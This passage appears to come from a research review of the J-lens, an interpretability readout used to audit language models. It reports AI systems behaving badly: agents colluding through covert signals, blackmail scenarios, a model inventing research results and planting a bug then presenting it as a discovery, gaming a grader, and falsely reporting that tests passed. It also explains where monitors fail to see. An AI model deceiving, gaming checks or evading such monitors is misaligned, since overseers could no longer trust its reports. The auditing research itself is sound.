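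An intervention supports part of this interpretation. In a card game, one agent signalled the card count to another through harmless-looking remarks. When the researchers swapped the directions for "Negative" and "HOT" in the receiver, it mistook 57% of negative counts for hot ones, compared with 2% before the swap and at most 2% after swaps of random words. They didn't run a similar test on the words for remorse or concealment, so those words could describe the instructions without influencing what the agents do.

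### What a missing word proves

Auditors will often want to know whether a list without suspicious words clears the model. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) faced a similar question in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them false. Each document came after a marked field that stated its fact. The trained model then tended to treat new false facts placed in that field as true. To see whether it still represented them as false, they counted words such as "false" and "wrong", in English and Chinese, in the J-lens's top ten.

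| Falsity words in the top ten, on average | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| False fact in the marked field | 0.534 | 0.013 |
| True fact in the marked field | 0.007 | 0.010 |

This suggests that the trained model no longer treats the fact as false, but training could also have moved the concept to a direction that the original lens doesn't detect. To check, the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model, and the difference between false and true facts was still at most 0.004. They also put another set of false statements in the prompt without the field. The falsity words reappeared at about 0.3 per list, compared with 1.74 in the original model, so the lens could still detect them.

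These checks make a fault in the lens unlikely, but the training could have removed the word "false" from the readout even if the model kept some other record that the fact is doubtful. The J-lens shows what a model is disposed to say, and the training documents had taught the model to continue as if whatever was in the field was true.

The behavioural evidence is inconclusive. When a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the trained model kept to the fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original, so the training had clearly changed more than the readout. But the readout didn't help to predict which facts the trained model would give up (an AUC of 0.47). After further reinforcement learning the AUC rose to 0.79, so a word missing from the readout can mean different things at two stages of the same model's training.

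The J-lens can also miss information that a model uses, as in the experiment where Claude kept track of line lengths but no numbers appeared in the lens's lists. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might bypass J-space if the model has practised it enough. The readout could therefore miss a dangerous disposition that has become automatic.

### Hits and false alarms compared

The figures below measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The backdoor results exclude the refusal words, and the evaluation-awareness figures are the estimates derived from the AUC.

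| Study | What counts as a hit | With the hidden state | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* | A word for the behaviour in the top ten (J++ lens) | 7 of 8 settings | 0 of 4 controls |
| Gurnee and colleagues, cheating coder | Deception words in the top ten | Common in all three versions | Essentially none |
| Gurnee and colleagues, hidden objective | "Reward" or "bias" in the top 25 | On all three kinds of prompt | On no prompt |
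| Donnelly and colleagues | A J-lens score above a threshold | About 20% | 5% |
| Molinari and Bettineschi | Any word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse | 86% | 33% |
| Molinari and Bettineschi | A word for remorse | 51% | 3% |

Two simple ratios show how much a result should change an auditor's mind. Finding a word multiplies the odds that the secret exists by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Not finding it multiplies them by

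(1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

For remorse in colluding agents, finding a word raises the odds 17-fold, while finding none only halves them. For evaluation awareness, a score above the threshold raises the odds fourfold, while a score below it lowers them by only 16%. With the broad collusion list, finding no word changes the odds more than finding one. Finding a word raises them 2.6-fold, and finding none cuts them to about a fifth.

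All these rates apply to secrets the researchers already knew. Nobody knows the hit rate for an unknown secret, so an auditor can't say how reassuring it is when a word is missing from the readout. The auditor can get a rough figure by planting a secret of the suspected kind in copies of the same model, using more than one training method, and counting how often the readout finds it.

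## Using labels in the audit of a deployed model

A production model has no planted secret that an auditor can check a suspicious word against. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains most of the published examples. It applies the J-lens to transcripts of Claude models from 2025 and early 2026. The word "fake" appears in several of these examples, with a different meaning each time.

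### The word "fake" in several audits

One safety test puts a model in charge of a company's email. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Gurnee and colleagues labelled Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal state with lists of words from its vocabulary as it processed these emails, before it wrote anything. The lists contained "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, "survival" and "threat" at the shutdown notice, and "leverage", "murder" and "solution" just before the reply. Early in the prompt, they also contained "fake" and "fictional".

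The word "murder" shouldn't be taken literally. In another experiment in the paper, a model read a list of animals whose first entry was "shark", and the readout already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Related words tend to appear together, so several alarming words on one list may count as only one piece of evidence.

"Fake" seemed to mean that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. To test whether this recognition affected its behaviour, the researchers collected related words from the lists, such as "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". They removed the words' J-lens directions from the middle layers at every position, and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

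| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| The written reasoning calls the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Removing the directions probably did more than stop the model from writing "this is a test". About 52 of the unaltered runs didn't mention a test either, and none of them involved blackmail. If leaving out the remark were enough to produce the altered model's 7% blackmail rate, a random sample of 52 runs would have about a 2% chance of containing no blackmail, though these runs weren't a random sample. Removing the directions for the same number of unrelated words would show whether general damage to the model could explain the rest of the effect.

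The altered model still refused in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds. The experiment suggests that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour, but not the main one.

A sparse autoencoder feature gives some further support. The texts that activated it most were about neutron capture, a conference in Tallinn and the Hubble constant, so a label based on them might have been "technical exposition". Its J-lens list contained "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the feature turned out to respond to hoaxes and April Fools' papers. It was also active on the blackmail prompt, where the model called the scenario a test in 28 of 50 runs. With the feature suppressed, it did so in 10 of 50.

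In the second audit, an automated auditor invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about. The model looked up interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team and releasing unsafe models. The model ignored these claims in its reply and described made-up research progress instead. At a position inside the search results, the J-lens list contained "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model.

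This is a useful lead, because nothing in the reply pointed to it. But it explains only why the model might have ignored the results, not why it made up others. The researchers also didn't test whether removing these words would have led the model to report the results.

In the third audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase, inserted one itself and decided to present it as a discovery. The label "panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed course. The label "fake", which described the bug the model was about to make, appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word about deception.

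The same word referred to the whole situation, someone else's text and the model's own work. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens gives a loose collection of concepts without showing how they relate, so an auditor needs other evidence to work out what is fake and who is faking it.

The timing of a word can also rule out an interpretation. In another transcript from the Opus 4.6 audit, a tool returned a wrong result, and the model silently replaced it with the correct one. "Hiding" appeared in the readout before the tool had returned anything, so it probably reflected the instructions, which described tool calls as private. "Secret" appeared after the wrong result and is better evidence that the model had noticed something to conceal.

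Alarming words also appear in harmless conversations. When users described hazards such as sanding old paint without a respirator, words like "danger", "unsafe" and "toxic" ranked at or near the top while the model was still reading, and they reflected concern for the user.

### Measuring suspicion of a test

Reading lists by hand doesn't scale to thousands of transcripts, so Gurnee and colleagues also reduced the J-lens output to one number:

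score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

They averaged this score over the middle layers and calculated it at the start of each of Opus 4.6's turns in a set of auditing transcripts, which gave about 94,000 positions. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, had flagged 198 of these positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The score separated the flagged positions from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853.

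That is a fairly strong relationship, but the score would make a poor alarm for something so rare. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 86 of the 198 flagged positions and nearly 4,700 unflagged ones, so about one alarm in 55 would match a flag. The score is more useful for choosing which transcripts to read first, or for comparing large groups of them.

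Further checks didn't depend on the autoencoder's flags. Steering the model towards or away from a direction for "this is a test" changed the score as expected in all six sets of evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to resemble real requests lowered the average score in all eleven sets where the researchers tried it, and the drop was statistically significant in eight.

The comparison with real use was less clear. Twelve of 16 evaluations scored higher on average than real coding sessions, but only ten scored higher than ordinary conversations. A conversation about a novel can raise the probability of "fictional" even if the model doesn't suspect a test, and in some evaluations the model may not suspect one either. The absolute score of a single transcript is therefore weak evidence of whether the model suspected a test.

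### Giving readouts to an auditing agent

In the most direct comparison of tools, an investigator agent based on Opus 4.6 examined six transcripts written by the same model and judged 18 claims about what the model had represented internally. The agent could request a readout at any position from the J-lens, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. A language model scored each answer out of ten, with half the points for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence. The researchers repeated each investigation ten times.

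| What happened in the transcript | Claims | J-lens compared with natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| The model declined to blackmail and never mentioned a test | 1 | About equal |
| It wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit" | 4 | About equal |
| It reported 491 when a rigged calculator had returned 492 | 4 | About equal |
| It kept working out 24 but answered 48 | 3 | About equal |
| It answered an English message in Russian | 3 | 6.0 against 9.9 |
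| Asked for an odd number, it gave 42 after seeing that even numbers earned a reward | 3 | 4.5 against 10.0 |

The J-lens agent also scored modestly higher than the sparse autoencoder agent on four claims and lower on one. This is a good result for a method that takes so little compute, especially since the agent could see only one layer and so couldn't follow the advice in its instructions to look for ideas that recurred across several.

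The weak result on reward hacking shows the limits of single-word labels. One claim was that the model registered having achieved a hidden goal and suspected it was being tested. The J-lens returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent called weak and ambiguous evidence. That conclusion seems right given those words, even though it received a low score.

One claim about language switching was that the model represented the user as Russian before reaching "vodka", the first obvious cue. The J-lens lists at the earlier positions contained no words specific to Russian, so the agent rejected the claim and the judge marked it wrong.

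### Where the reference answers came from

That mark depends on the reference answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached by analysing the same transcripts with natural language autoencoders. An agent using the autoencoder therefore had an advantage, because it saw the kind of evidence behind the reference answers. If the autoencoder was wrong about a transcript, an agent with a better tool would lose points for disagreeing.

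The researchers had checked the answers in other ways, but some checks are stronger than others. For the language switch, they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. This supports the general explanation that the model was guessing at a user's "real" language, but it doesn't settle whether the model had already guessed Russian before "vodka". The model could have done so later in the message, so the J-lens agent may have been right.

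The answer about the rigged calculator has better support. Attribution graphs, which trace the influence of individual features on an output, showed that the model had computed 491 in advance and relied on that value more than on the tool's result.

For the reward example, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered with a random vector. This is good evidence that the model was using information about the reward, but the experiment doesn't test the further claim that the model suspected it was being evaluated.

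The autoencoder is also an imperfect reference for whether a model is aware of being tested. On the blackmail test, the model openly wrote about being tested in more transcripts than the autoencoder detected awareness in. This is partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even tokens right next to the model's remarks about a test had descriptions that didn't mention one.

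All three versions of the agent in the benchmark had an interpretability tool, so the comparison doesn't show how well an agent would do with the transcript alone. A careful reader may not need a readout to see the conflict when a model writes "The answer is TWENTY-FOUR" and then answers 48.

The audited model, the investigator and the starting point for the autoencoder were also all Opus 4.6. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's later evaluations, that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. A benchmark with a different investigator and a transcript-only condition would address both gaps.

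Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, using the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit biases in its scoring system. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause of the misbehaviour without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the agents succeeded only when the natural language autoencoder was trained on a layer just before the middle of the network. With one trained two thirds of the way up, the explanations often included particular biases but never the scoring system that connected them. The comparison didn't include the J-lens.

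### Views on using readouts in audits

Anthropic's researchers argue that the J-lens takes little enough compute to run on large numbers of transcripts and flag some for review. They don't claim that it would catch every dangerous plan, since it can miss well-practised behaviour and ideas without a single-word name. They also report that they can't make sense of some lists in the middle layers and don't know why.

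Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders, which need more compute than vocabulary labels, in audits before release. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case from that model's audit in which they revealed apparent reasoning about a grader. The model had been told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". According to the autoencoders' descriptions, the model treated this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

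A later system card, for Claude Fable 5, reports how often this happened in coding environments where models were likely to try to game the grader, according to a summary on the company blog Digital Applied (2026). About 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% showed the model exploiting it. These figures are hard to interpret without the tool's false-alarm rate on ungraded episodes.

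In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of commentaries that Anthropic invited, two neuroscientists describe the covert thoughts in J-space as one of the original paper's most extraordinary discoveries. They regard words such as "fake" and "poison" as clear signs of hidden deliberation. This claim goes further than the evidence in the prompt-injection case, where the words show at most that the model had recognised something suspicious.

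In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, expects the J-lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. Nanda expects false positives, partly from errors in the method and partly from people misreading correct lists. Nanda also wouldn't be surprised if the lens contributed nothing to a particular investigation, but adds that almost no existing interpretability method can be relied on to contribute every time.

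Nanda found the prompt-injection case most impressive as a source of hypotheses, because the explanation hadn't been obvious from the transcript. The Opus 4.6 cases were less persuasive as evidence of practical value. In two of them, anyone could see the misconduct by reading the transcript. Picking out suspicious words in transcripts of misconduct also doesn't show how often the same words appear in innocent ones.

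Nanda and Anthropic would both use the lens to decide where to look, and neither would clear a model based on the lens's results, so they disagree less than these descriptions suggest. Nanda's distinction between suggesting a hypothesis and confirming it seems right for a readout by itself. A J-lens direction can help confirm a hypothesis when researchers use it in a well-controlled intervention, but the evidence then comes from the change in behaviour.

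### An audit procedure

A procedure for auditors can build in these limits from the start.

1. **Write down the questions before looking at any readouts.** "Is the model deceptive?" is too broad. "When the model reports that a task is finished, does it represent the report as false?" can be tested. The auditor should also list the words that would count, the harmless explanations for them, and how often they would have to appear.

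2. **Choose positions and layers in advance.** Useful positions include the end of the user's message, the start of the reply, the boundaries of tool calls and the words where the model commits to an action. Random positions should be included too. When a model read a list that changed from one category of words to another, the old category disappeared from the J-lens within a few words, so a sparse sample could easily miss a brief thought. For the J-lens, the auditor should sample the whole band of readable middle layers.

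3. **Log every readout, including the meaningless ones.** With 200 transcripts, 50 positions and 20 layers, there are 200,000 lists. If only one list in 10,000 contained a suspicious word by chance, that would still produce 20 apparent discoveries. Readers need lists from matched ordinary transcripts mixed in, without knowing which are which. Nanda suggests giving the top ten words from every position and layer to a language model, which would make this feasible at scale.

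4. **Test each lead by changing the prompt, then by changing the model.** The first test should alter the suspected fact while keeping the topic the same. If the readout changes as predicted, the auditor can intervene on the labelled direction and measure an outcome that doesn't depend on the model writing the label's words. Both tests need fresh transcripts, because the ones that produced the lead were selected for containing the word.

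5. **Report negative results with a miss rate.** If a share s of transcripts contains the behaviour and the method detects it with probability h, estimated from copies of the model with a planted behaviour, then

chance of finding nothing in n transcripts = (1 − s × h)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in a share s of transcripts and the method detects it with hit rate h, the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts falls to 5% when s is about 3 / (n × h). Finding nothing in 300 transcripts would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above 1% if the method never missed, but only a rate above 2.5% if its hit rate was 40%. Both figures assume that the transcripts are a random sample of the model's use. The second also assumes that the hit rate, measured on a planted behaviour, is the same for the natural one.

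### From a suspicious word to a graded finding

Suppose a company uses a model to write and test software. An auditor notices "fake" in the J-lens list just as the model begins to report that all tests have passed. The label is a lead, the lowest of four grades. It could mean that the model is about to lie, that it thinks the whole task is artificial, or that the tests use "mock data", a standard term for made-up inputs.

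The auditor reruns the tests for 400 such reports and finds that 40 of the reports were false. "Fake" or a related word appears in the lists for 60% of the false reports and 15% of the true ones. This difference no longer looks like strong evidence once the auditor separates the tests that use mock data from the rest.

| Reports with "fake" or a related word | False reports | True reports |
|---|---|---|
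| Tests with mock data | 21 of 30 | 39 of 60 |
| Tests without mock data | 3 of 10 | 15 of 300 |
| All tests | 24 of 40 | 54 of 360 |

In tests with mock data, the words are almost as common in true reports as in false ones. Most of the overall difference arises because false reports more often involved mock data. A difference remains in the other tests, but it is based on only three reports. So far the auditor has found a pattern, which is the second grade, but can't yet say what it means.

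The auditor next takes 100 new transcripts without mock data and makes four versions of each. In each version, the test either passes or fails, and the auditor supplies either a true or a false report. The table shows how many lists immediately after the report contain one of the words.

| Test result | Report says all tests passed | Report says one test failed |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | 6 | 31 |
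| One test failed | 34 | 8 |

The words appear when the report doesn't match the result. They are rare when the model accurately reports a failure, so bad news alone doesn't explain them. This supports a content claim, the third grade, that the model's state contains information that the report is false. However, the auditor wrote the reports and took these readings afterwards, so the readings don't show that the model plans to deceive anyone.

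In the last test, the auditor checks whether the model uses this information. The auditor supplies a false report, and the model then corrects itself in 60 of 200 runs. This falls to 22 when the auditor removes the directions for the words, but only to 57 when the auditor removes the same number of unrelated directions. A correction such as "one test failed" doesn't need any of the removed words, so blocking those words is unlikely to explain the drop. The auditor now has evidence of use, the highest grade, but it shows the model using the information to correct its mistakes, which is quite different from the original suspicion.

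| Grade | Evidence required | What the audit report may state in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | A suspicious word in a readout | "The word *fake* appeared at the start of a report on test results." |
| Pattern | The word is more common than in matched controls | "Such words were more common before false reports, but mostly because those tests used mock data." |
| Content | The word follows the suspected fact when the prompt changes | "After a report, the model's internal state often reflects whether the report was false." |
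| Use | An intervention changes behaviour as predicted, and controls don't | "The model uses this information when it corrects a false report." |

These statements leave open whether the model lies deliberately. That suspicion is still a lead, based on three false reports in tests without mock data. The auditor also can't use the readout to confirm that an individual report is true, because the words were missing after about two thirds of the false ones. The company's most pressing problem is that one report in ten was false, which the auditor discovered by rerunning the tests.
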